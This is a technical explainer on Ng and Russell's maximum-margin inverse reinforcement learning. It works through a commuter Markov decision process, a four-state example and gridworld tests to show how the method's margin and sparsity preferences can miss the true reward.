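# Ng and Russell's maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, and what it cannot learn from a single environment

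## What does inverse reinforcement learning ask, and what did Ng and Russell take as given?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, based on how much the agent gains from being there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts with behaviour, such as a driver's or a foraging bee's, and looks for rewards under which that behaviour would be the best choice.

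Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse reinforcement learning problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller. In the 1970s, economists took up similar questions to infer utility functions from observed choices. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms for it.

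### The Markov decision process

Ng and Russell set the problem in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. For example, a commuter can be in one of three states: at the office, on the road, or at home. In each state she has two actions, heading for home and heading for the office. From the office, heading for home puts her on the road at the next time step. On the road, heading for home gets her home with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves her on the road for another step, while heading for the office always gets her back there in one step. At home, heading for home means staying there, and heading for the office puts her back on the road.

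Each action has a transition matrix that holds these probabilities. The row is the current state and the column the next one, in the order office, road, home:

$$P_{\text{home}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{office}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so how long she has already sat in traffic makes no difference.

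The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future; in this example it is 0.8. The reward function $R$ gives 0 for the office, −1 for the road and 1 for home. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use the word "environment" for the states, actions, transition matrices and discount factor together, but not the rewards. The observer in the inverse problem is given the environment without the reward function.

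A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The commuter's policy is to head for home wherever she is. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward she can expect from there on, and it satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\pi(s)}(s,s')\, V^\pi(s').$$

At home she collects 1 at every step for ever, which comes to $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. On the road the equation reads $v = -1 + 0.8\,(0.75 \cdot 5 + 0.25\,v)$, so $v = 2.5$. At the office the value is $0 + 0.8 \cdot 2.5 = 2$. The Q-value of an action is the same kind of total, except that she takes that action now and goes back to her policy afterwards:

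$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, V^\pi(s').$$

| State | Reward | Q-value of heading for home | Q-value of heading for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Road | −1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Home | 1 | 5 | 3 |

In every state, the action she takes has the higher Q-value. In a Markov decision process, this is enough to make her policy optimal, meaning that no other policy does better from any starting state.

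### The problem turned round

In the inverse problem, the rewards are hidden. The observer knows the two matrices and the discount factor, and sees that the commuter always heads for home. Amin and Singh write $\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)$ for the set of policies that are optimal in environment $E$ under reward function $R$. Given $E$ and the observed policy $\pi$, the task is to find the reward functions $R$ for which $\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(E,R)$.

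Suppose the rewards for being at the office and at home are fixed at 0 and 1, and only the reward $r$ for being on the road is unknown. Recalculating the Q-values with $r$ in place of −1 shows that her policy is optimal for every $r$ from −3 to 1. Below −3, traffic would be so unpleasant that she would do better to stay at work. Above 1, she would like driving more than being home, and would go out again as soon as she arrived. The true value of −1 is in this interval, but her behaviour doesn't distinguish it from the other values there. If all three rewards are unknown, the set of solutions is even larger, and it includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call this abundance of solutions degeneracy and treat it as the key issue in all their algorithms.

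Russell's 1998 statement of the problem was looser and in one respect more demanding. The observer had to determine an agent's reward function from measurements of its behaviour over time, "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. Two years later, Ng and Russell replaced the physical model with a set of transition matrices and dropped the sensory inputs, since the agent and the observer both see the state directly in the formal problem. They also replaced the variety of circumstances with one policy in one environment. Amin and Singh list Ng and Russell's paper first among the work that infers rewards from data gathered in a fixed environment.

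In the formal problem, the consequences of the commuter's actions never vary, although a complete policy does cover different circumstances in the sense that it includes every state, such as being at home or stuck on the road. This limits what an observer can learn. Suppose roadworks cut the chance of getting home in a given step from 0.75 to 0.2. A commuter now sets off only if the road reward is above −0.8, so one with a road reward of −1 stays at the office, while one with a road reward of 0 still leaves. Before the roadworks, the two behaved identically in every state. If "a variety of circumstances" includes changes of this kind, the observer in Russell's statement has strictly more information than the one in the formal problem.

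### Why look for a reward at all

Copying the commuter's policy is enough to reproduce her behaviour in today's traffic. There are several reasons to recover her reward as well, and some depend more than others on the recovered reward being the true one.

Ng and Russell give one scientific use for inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find out which reward function a natural system is optimizing. Researchers had already built reinforcement learning models of foraging bees and birdsong, and such models need a reward function. A modeller may be confident that a bee weighs nectar against distance and danger but have no idea of the weights. Amin and Singh add the examples of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze and a marketer who watches visitors to a website to estimate what they would pay for. In these cases the goal is to learn the reward function itself,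 so an incorrect one is a failure even if it fits the behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning is also used to learn a skill from an expert, which the field calls apprenticeship learning. Driving is the usual example. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) imagine a designer writing a reward for a car that merges onto a congested freeway. An action earns plus one if it brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and minus one if it does the opposite. This reward omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and adjusts them by trial and error. It may be easier to record good drivers and infer the trade-offs they make. Arora and Doshi's best-known case is a remotely controlled helicopter, for which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used them to train advanced manoeuvres.

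Apprenticeship, though, depends least on finding the true reward. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Ramachandran and Amir accordingly treat learning the reward and learning to act like the expert as two separate tasks. Successful imitation, including in the helicopter work, is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the expert's reward.

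Transfer, the use of a reward learned in one environment to plan in another, bears most directly on the choice between one environment and several. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the underlying point that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. In the roadworks example, following the old policy in the new traffic sends the commuter out of the office at an expected loss of about 0.44, when staying put would lose her nothing. Someone who knew her rewards could have worked out the better policy before the roadworks began. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument about econometric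 models. Such models summarize people's decision rules, but people revise those rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old behaviour is misleading about the new.

The argument is sound, but only for the true reward function. An observer who had settled on a road reward of 0 would have explained the commuter's behaviour perfectly but wrongly predicted that she would drive into the roadworks. Cao and colleagues point out that finding rewards that fit the observed policy is often not enough, because only the agent's actual rewards support valid predictions in a changed environment. Such predictions are Ng and Russell's best reason for wanting a reward, but they are also what their formal problem, with its single environment, is least able to provide.

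Russell later proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values, which nobody knows how to write down in full. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split a person's reward into a part specific to the task and a part that stays the same across tasks, such as concern for health, money, and legal and moral principles. A car rewarded only for parallel parking might park neatly but box in its neighbours, because its reward leaves out courtesy towards other drivers, which belongs to the constant part. The constant part has to transfer to tasks no one has demonstrated yet, and the stakes are higher than in ordinary transfer. Amin and colleagues say that failing to identify the reward puts in question how well and how safely a machine will act on it elsewhere.

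### The assumptions

Ng and Russell's formal problem rests on five assumptions.

- The observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities of every action, including actions the expert never takes.
- The state is fully visible to expert and observer alike, and together with the action it fixes the odds of the next state.
- The expert acts optimally, without slips or misjudgements.
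- The reward depends only on the state, so anything the expert dislikes about an action has to show up in the states it leads to.
- The observer knows the expert's action in every state or, in the weaker version, has a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

Ng and Russell assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, and this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues describe how to estimate the probabilities from demonstrations by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. This works if the expert takes every action often enough in every state, which is possible in their model because the expert favours better actions but gives every action some probability. Ng and Russell's expert always takes the same action in a given state. The commuter never turns round on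 the road, so a thousand recorded commutes contain no evidence about where turning round would lead. The observer needs that information to compare the Q-value of turning round with that of the action the commuter takes.

Full visibility is a strong requirement outside simulations. If the commuter hears a traffic report that the observer does not, her late evenings at work will look like a dislike of home. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for relaxing the usual set-up, points out that standard accounts often leave an earlier step unexplained: how raw observations of a person become a record of actions, or how one knows which other actions were available. The commuter example assumes from the start that she has two.

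Ng and Russell assume that the expert's policy is optimal in every state. If it is suboptimal in even one, the true reward function is not among the solutions.

Restricting rewards to states makes the search smaller. With three states and two actions, the observer looks for three numbers, rather than the six needed for rewards on state-action pairs. The restriction also makes some rewards harder to express. A toll for turning round on the road, for example, would need an extra state to record that it had just been paid. Arora and Doshi list rewards on states, on state-action pairs and on whole transitions as alternative forms. Later authors do not all use the same form, so results from different papers are not always about the same unknown.

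Knowing the expert's full policy means knowing what she would do even in states she never visits. Amin and colleagues call this unrealistic when she cannot reach some states from where she starts, and Ng and Russell describe learning from sampled trajectories as more realistic. Arora and Doshi make the same point about traffic, where recordings of real merges exist but nobody has a table of what a driver would do in every contingency. When the recordings have gaps, more reward functions fit them. If the commuter's recordings stop at her front door, the observer never sees her stay home, and the upper limit of 1 on the road reward disappears, because someone who valued driving above all else would have behaved the same way up to that point.

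## How does the maximum-margin method choose a reward?

When the observer knows the expert's action in every state, Ng and Russell's method has two steps. The first uses a theorem to identify exactly which reward functions make the expert's policy optimal, without any judgment about which rewards are plausible. The second picks one of these functions with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so standard software can solve it quickly. The choice is based on two preferences, one for rewards that make the expert's choices clear-cut and one for simple rewards, and most of what is disputable about the method comes from these preferences.

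### The condition for optimality

We can call the expert's action $a_1$ in every state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that this loses no generality. If the expert turns left in one state and right in another, the observer can relabel the actions in each state and rearrange the rows of the transition matrices to match. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ is then the transition matrix of the expert's whole policy.

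The earlier equation for the value of a state is known as the Bellman equation. With the rewards and values of all states written as vectors $R$ and $V$, it reads

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, and it equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$ The $n$-th power of $P_{a_1}$ holds the probabilities of being in each state $n$ steps from now. Each entry of the inverse is therefore an expected number of visits to a state, in which a visit $n$ steps ahead counts as only $\gamma^n$ of a visit. For the commuter, it is

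$$(I - 0.8\,P_{\text{home}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1.25 & 3.75 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

From the office, she can expect one discounted visit to the office (the present one), one to the road and three to home. With rewards of 0, −1 and 1 respectively, her expected discounted reward is 2, the same value the Bellman equation gave earlier.

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state:

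$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a_1}(s,s')\,V(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{a}(s,s')\,V(s').$$

The reward $R(s)$ stands on both sides and cancels, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. The factor $\gamma$ cancels too. What remains is $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$, and substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's theorem: a policy that takes $a_1$ everywhere is optimal if and only if

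$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The inequality must hold in each state separately. Every step of the derivation is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

The expression is easiest to read from right to left, starting with the unknown reward $R$. The inverse matrix converts rewards into long-run values, assuming the agent keeps to the expert's policy. Multiplying by $P_{a_1} - P_a$ then gives the expected value of the next state after $a_1$ minus the expected value of the next state after $a$. Multiplying that result by $\gamma$ gives the gap between the two Q-values. In Amin and Singh's version, the agent receives a state's reward on arriving there, so the same expression is the gap in Q-values without the extra factor. The factor of $\gamma$ affects the scale of the margins but not which rewards satisfy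 the condition.

For the commuter there is one alternative action and there are three states, so the condition consists of three inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{office:} &\quad -R(\text{office}) + 0.25\,R(\text{road}) + 0.75\,R(\text{home}) \ge 0 \\ \text{road:} &\quad -R(\text{office}) - 0.6875\,R(\text{road}) + 1.6875\,R(\text{home}) \ge 0 \\ \text{home:} &\quad -1.25\,R(\text{road}) + 1.25\,R(\text{home}) \ge 0 \end{aligned}$$

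The home inequality means that home is at least as good as the road. The office inequality means that the office is no better than a mixture of one part road and three parts home. The road inequality follows from these two. With the office reward fixed at 0 and the home reward at 1, the conditions again restrict the road reward to the interval from −3 to 1.

### The feasible set

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that satisfy the condition. With $m$ states and $k$ actions, the condition consists of $m(k-1)$ inequalities, each of which divides the space of possible rewards with a flat boundary and keeps one side. If the observer also assumes that no reward is larger than some $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the feasible set is a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. "Convex" means that if two reward functions explain the expert's policy, every weighted average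 of them does too. Convexity makes it practical to search the region for the best point by some criterion, since an algorithm that improves its answer step by step can't get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

The region can be large. If all three of the commuter's rewards lie between −1 and 1, about 29 per cent of the possible combinations make her policy optimal.

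The zero reward is always a solution because it makes both sides of every inequality in the condition zero. Every constant reward is also a solution. If every state has the same reward $c$, every state has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it makes no difference where an action leads. For the same reason, adding a constant to any solution gives another solution. The commuter's inequalities show this, since the coefficients in each row add up to zero. Multiplying a solution by a positive number also gives a solution, as long as the result stays within the bound.

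Further observation cannot rule out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with preferences. Amin and Singh point out that an algorithm that reliably recognized the indifferent agent would therefore misjudge the agent with preferences. They conclude that it is reasonable not to require an algorithm to identify the zero reward. Ng and Russell's method likewise assumes that the expert has preferences, and looks for a non-zero reward wherever one is available.

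Sometimes the method can choose only a constant reward, because no other reward makes the observed behaviour optimal. Suppose a person can stay in either of two rooms but always walks to the other one. Leaving the first room is optimal only if the second is worth at least as much, and leaving the second is optimal only if the first is worth at least as much. The two values must be equal, so the two rooms must have the same reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a practical problem with animals that pursue one subgoal after another, because treating their recorded behaviour as a single policy may leave only constant rewards.

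### The linear program

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell solve the following problem:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximize} \quad & \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)| \\ \text{subject to} \quad & (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } a \ne a_1, \\ & |R(s)| \le R_{\max} \quad \text{for all } s. \end{aligned}$$

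Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of $P_a$ for state $s$. The first constraint restricts the search to the feasible set, so the expert's policy is optimal under any reward the method returns.

The first term of the objective is the sum of the margins, each divided by $\gamma$. In each state, the minimum selects the alternative whose value is closest to that of the expert's action. Amin and Singh's rationale is that a reward best explains the expert's action when that action beats the alternatives by a wide gap. Maximizing the margins rules out constant rewards, whose margins are all zero, but it is harder to justify as a way of choosing among the remaining rewards. An optimal expert takes the better action however small its advantage, and the theorem gives no reason to think that real preferences produce wide gaps. People often choose between options that are nearly equal in value. Amin and Singh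 describe any objective of this kind as ultimately heuristic, and the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same word.

The minimum matters when there are more than two actions. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides on Ng and Russell's paper, shows a version that adds up the gaps to all the alternatives instead. For example, the expert's action might be better than each of two alternatives by 1 under one candidate reward, while under another it ties with the first alternative and is better than the second by 5. Adding the gaps selects the second candidate, with a total of 5 against 2, because of the one large gap. Taking the minimum selects the first candidate, with 1 against 0, and under that reward the expert had a reason to reject both alternatives.

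Adding over states allows the same kind of trade-off, and here Ng and Russell's program does not prevent it. A wide margin in one state can make up for a margin of zero in another. Where the margin is zero, the expert's action is only tied for best, so a small error in the transition probabilities may make it worse than an alternative. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers the case where the observer must estimate those probabilities from data. It replaces the linear program with a support vector machine, a classification method that looks for the widest gap between two groups of points, and keeps a penalty on absolute rewards. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than Ng and Russell's program at finding rewards that make the policy optimal under the true probabilities.

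The program needs the bound $R_{\max}$ because margins grow in proportion to rewards. Without it, doubling a reward function would double its score, and the program would have no best solution. Zhu and colleagues note that the choice of bound doesn't affect which states receive a non-zero reward, and say users can pick any positive number. The absolute size of the recovered rewards therefore carries no information about the expert.

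The second term of the objective is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, in any state. A state gets a non-zero reward only if this raises the sum of the margins by more than the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ tends to leave rewards in fewer states. Ng and Russell prefer rewards in few states because they consider them simpler. A penalty on squared rewards would be less suitable because it is almost zero for very small rewards, so the solution would tend to contain many of them.

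As it stands, the problem isn't yet a linear program, since it contains a minimum and absolute values. The minimum goes first. For each state, introduce a new unknown $t_s$, require it to be no larger than the gap to each alternative, and maximize the sum of the $t_s$:

$$t_s \le \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \qquad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

Because the program maximizes every $t_s$, each one equals the smallest gap in its state at the solution, even though the constraints are all linear. The absolute values are handled the same way. A second unknown $u_s$ must be at least $R(s)$ and at least $-R(s)$, and the objective subtracts $\lambda u_s$, so at the solution $u_s$ equals $|R(s)|$. If every $t_s$ must also be at least zero, then so must every gap, and the optimality condition needs no separate constraints.

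Ng and Russell hadn't described how they solved the problem, so Zhu and colleagues published this reformulation with about thirty lines of code. They recommend the program for neuroscience and psychology, where later analyses may build on the recovered reward and need it to be reproducible. Any correct solver will find the linear program's best value, so two laboratories that enter the same policy and the same $\lambda$ will normally get the same reward, though it may not be the animal's actual reward.

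### When only zero is left

If $\lambda$ is high enough, the penalty on every non-zero reward function exceeds its total margin, and the program returns zero. The threshold is sharp because doubling the rewards doubles both the sum of the margins and the sum of absolute rewards, leaving the ratio of the first to the second unchanged. The program returns a non-zero reward function if the highest such ratio in the feasible set is above $\lambda$, and zero if it is below. The threshold therefore does not depend on the bound $R_{\max}$.

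Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a value $\lambda^{\max}$ from which zero is guaranteed to be optimal. Write $J(R)$ for the negative of the sum of the margins. Then

$$\lambda^{\max} = \inf_{z \in \partial J(0)} \|z\|_\infty,$$

where $\partial J(0)$ is the set of slopes of $J$ at the zero reward, and $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $z$. With only two actions, $J$ is linear and has a single slope, so $\lambda^{\max}$ is simply the largest amount by which one unit of reward in one state can change the total margin. The formula ignores the optimality constraints, so in some environments the program may reach zero slightly earlier.

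They suggest setting $\lambda$ just below the threshold, to get the simplest reward that isn't trivial. Their code finds this value by bisection. It solves the program at the midpoint of an interval. If the best score is zero, $\lambda$ was too high and the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise, it becomes the new lower end. The search stops when the interval is narrow and the current solution isn't zero. The user doesn't have to choose $\lambda$, but this rule finds the sparsest explanation, so it is only as good as the assumption that the expert's reward is sparse.

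### A four-state example

The program is easy to solve by hand in a small environment. One such environment has four states, A, B, C and D, and a discount factor of 0.5. From A, the action "left" leads to B and "right" leads to C. No action leads from A to D. B, C and D are absorbing, meaning that an agent in one of them stays there whatever it does. The expert goes left from A.

With "left" as $a_1$, the two factors of the optimality condition are

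$$P_{\text{left}} - P_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.5\,P_{\text{left}})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first row of the difference matters, because the two actions have the same effect everywhere but in A. The 2s in the inverse reflect that an agent in an absorbing state collects its reward at every step, and $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Multiplying out gives $2R(B) - 2R(C) \ge 0$, or

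$$R(B) \ge R(C).$$

This is everything the expert's behaviour reveals. It puts no restriction at all on A or D.

With $R_{\max} = 1$, the program maximizes

$$2R(B) - 2R(C) - \lambda\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)| + |R(D)|\big).$$

Each unit of positive reward in B adds 2 to the margin and $\lambda$ to the penalty. Each unit of negative reward in C does the same. Rewards in A and D add nothing to the margin but still add $\lambda$ per unit to the penalty. So for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 2, the program returns $R(B) = 1$, $R(C) = -1$ and $R(A) = R(D) = 0$. For any $\lambda$ above 2, it returns zero everywhere. At $\lambda = 2$, the margin and penalty terms for B and C cancel, so there are many equally good solutions. At $\lambda = 0$, B and C keep their values of 1 and −1, but A and D can take any value within the bound, and the values returned depend on the software.

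The expert's choice supports only the ordering of B and C. The method makes the difference between them as large as the bound permits. An expert who slightly preferred B would therefore produce the same result as one who strongly preferred it. So would an expert who was indifferent and happened to go left, because the program maximizes the margin for whatever choice it is given. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.9 doesn't make the estimate more moderate either, because each reward in the solution is either at its limit or at zero.

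A has a reward of zero because the agent collects it before either action takes effect, and D has a reward of zero because the expert couldn't get there. In both cases there was no evidence about the reward, so the penalty set it to zero. If the solution is read as an estimate of the expert's preferences, it places D exactly halfway between B and C, which matters once another environment makes D reachable.

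Even C's rank depends on the lower bound set for rewards. Zhu and colleagues mention that an observer who knows that rewards are non-negative can replace the lower bound of $-R_{\max}$ with zero, and their code for tuning $\lambda$ does this. For the same expert behavior in the four-state example, the program then returns 1 for B and 0 for every other state, so C is now as good as D instead of worse.

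### What the penalty does to the commuter's reward

In the four-state example, the penalty is either harmless or fatal. The commuter's case shows the stages in between. Adding up the left-hand sides of her three inequalities gives the total margin:

$$-2\,R(\text{office}) - 1.6875\,R(\text{road}) + 3.6875\,R(\text{home}).$$

Each state's reward is at its limit when $\lambda$ is smaller than the absolute value of that state's coefficient, and zero when $\lambda$ is larger. These rewards all lie in the feasible set, so the constraints don't change them. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the solutions are as follows.

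| | Office | Road | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.69 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ from 1.69 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ from 2 to 3.69 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\lambda$ above 3.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of $\lambda$ yields the true reward, although it is feasible and within the bound. The method passes over it because its total margin is 5.375, while the solution at small values of $\lambda$ reaches 7.375 by making the office unpleasant as well. For $\lambda$ between 1.69 and 2, the estimated reward ranks the road above the office, but the commuter actually prefers the office. The tuning rule sets $\lambda$ just below the threshold, which gives a reward of 1 for home and 0 for the rest and so omits her dislike of driving.

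The table also shows that the penalty can differ between two solutions that describe the same preferences. The solution for small $\lambda$ is −1, −1 and 1, and the one for $\lambda$ between 2 and 3.69 is 0, 0 and 1. Doubling the second and subtracting 1 from every state gives the first. Amin and Singh prove that this kind of change, which only alters the units and the zero point, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, never affects behaviour in any environment. Yet the penalty is three times as large for the first solution, so part of what it counts as complexity is only the choice of where to put zero. Between these two solutions, as $\lambda$ increases, there is also one with different preferences, so raising $\lambda$ doesn't simply remove detail from an otherwise stable estimate.

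### The gridworld test

Ng and Russell's first experiment used a gridworld, a 5-by-5 board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the upper right corner, which is absorbing. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. The program receives the optimal policy and the transition probabilities, and has to recover the rewards of all 25 squares from 75 inequalities.

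In the figures that The Gradient reproduces from the paper, the estimated reward becomes simpler as $\lambda$ increases. The programmer Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, repeated the test with the same board and noise, and reports that the reward recovered from a trained agent's policy "closely approximated the true reward", but does not quantify the match. An earlier implementation by Alger (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, follows the same procedure. The code computes the optimal policy for a known reward, passes it to the linear program and plots the reward that the program returns.

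The method works here in the sense that the program finds a sensible reward and puts it in roughly the right place. But the test suits the method unusually well, because the true reward has one non-zero entry and the penalty favours rewards with few non-zero entries. The commuter's reward has two non-zero entries, one of them negative, and the program does not recover it at any setting.

The board is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal, so going up and going right are equally good on the diagonal squares, and the true reward has a margin of zero there. The expert's policy must still specify one action on each of these squares. A reward that slightly favours the squares on the chosen side gives that action a positive margin, so a program with little or no penalty can select such a reward even though the choice of action was arbitrary. A larger penalty counteracts this, which is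 a reason to use one on a board with a single rewarded square.

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger version and did measure the result. They used a 16-by-16 board, where the agent can also stay where it is and the chance of a random move is 10 per cent. With $\lambda = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 100$, the program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where 1 means the two are proportional. The optimal policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of the states.

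Zhu and colleagues compare the 0.85 with a similarity of about zero for a random reward. That baseline is right for random rewards centred on zero, but two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Cosine similarity depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which the expert's behaviour doesn't determine. One would also expect complete agreement rather than 94 per cent, since the program admits only rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. The gap is most likely due to ties. The constraint allows a margin of zero, and where the margin is zero, a planner using the recovered reward may choose a different action from the expert's.

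In all these tests, the researchers judged the recovered reward in the environment that had produced it. They compared it with the true reward on the same board, or compared the two policies under the same transition probabilities. Comparing policies is a particularly weak test, because the optimality constraint already guarantees that they agree, apart from ties and rounding errors. Every non-zero row of the commuter's table would pass this test perfectly, including the one in which she prefers traffic to her office.

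## How does the method work with features and sampled trajectories?

The tabular linear program has one unknown for every state, and the observer must know the expert's action in every state. Neither condition is practical for a car on a motorway, whose position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell gave a second and a third algorithm for such cases. The second builds the reward from a short list of features but still assumes that the observer knows the expert's policy. The third works from recorded demonstrations alone. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng developed the third into an algorithm with a performance guarantee.

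### Rewards as weighted sums of features

A feature $\phi_i$ assigns a number to each state, such as 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 if it isn't. The observer chooses $d$ features in advance and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

The observer only has to find the $d$ weights, however many states there are. The tabular reward is the special case with a separate feature for each state.

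The expert's values are also linear in the weights. Let $V_i$ be the value function that the expert's policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the whole reward. Then $V = \alpha_1 V_1 + \dots + \alpha_d V_d$. Once the observer has calculated or simulated each $V_i$, the comparison between the expert's action and any alternative is linear in the weights, so linear programming still applies.

Two difficulties remain. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so nobody can write down an inequality for each. Ng and Russell's answer, as Parr describes it, is to check the inequalities only at a finite sample of states $S_0$. The other difficulty is that the features may be unable to express the expert's true reward. In that case, there may be no weights except zero that make the expert's policy optimal, and a program with strict constraints would return nothing useful. Ng and Russell therefore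 allow violations and charge for them:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \neq a_1} p\Big( \sum_{s'} \big(P_{a_1}(s,s') - P_a(s,s')\big)\, V(s') \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\alpha_i| \le 1,$$

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

With continuous states, an expectation over next states replaces the inner sum. The objective increases by one for each unit by which the expert's action beats the best alternative and decreases by two for each unit by which it falls short. Mario Martin's lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning describe this doubling in the second algorithm. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the formula for $p$ in the third algorithm and add that Ng and Russell chose the coefficient of 2 heuristically. Since $p(x)$ is the smaller of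 $x$ and $2x$, the device that removed the minimum from the tabular version also keeps this problem a linear program.

The commuter example shows what can happen when the features are too poor. Suppose the observer's only feature is being indoors, which is 1 at the office and at home and 0 on the road. With a weight of 1, the gaps between her action and the alternative are −0.25 at the office, 0.6875 on the road and 1.25 at home. With a weight of −1, the signs reverse. At least one inequality fails either way, so strict constraints would force the weight to zero. The penalized score is $-0.5 + 0.6875 + 1.25 = 1.4375$ for a weight of 1 and −3.625 for a weight of −1, so the program returns a weight of 1, which implies that she likes being indoors. If Ng and Russell had multiplied violations by 8 instead of 2, the program would have returned zero.

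This solution is worse than its score suggests. Two of the three gaps are positive, but an agent that plans with the recovered reward agrees with the commuter in only one state. It stays at the office and turns back from the road, because the recovered reward makes staying at the office worthwhile. Each gap measures the effect of departing from the expert's policy once and then returning to it. If all the inequalities hold, the expert's policy is optimal, but if one fails, the best policy can also differ from the expert's in states where the inequalities still hold.

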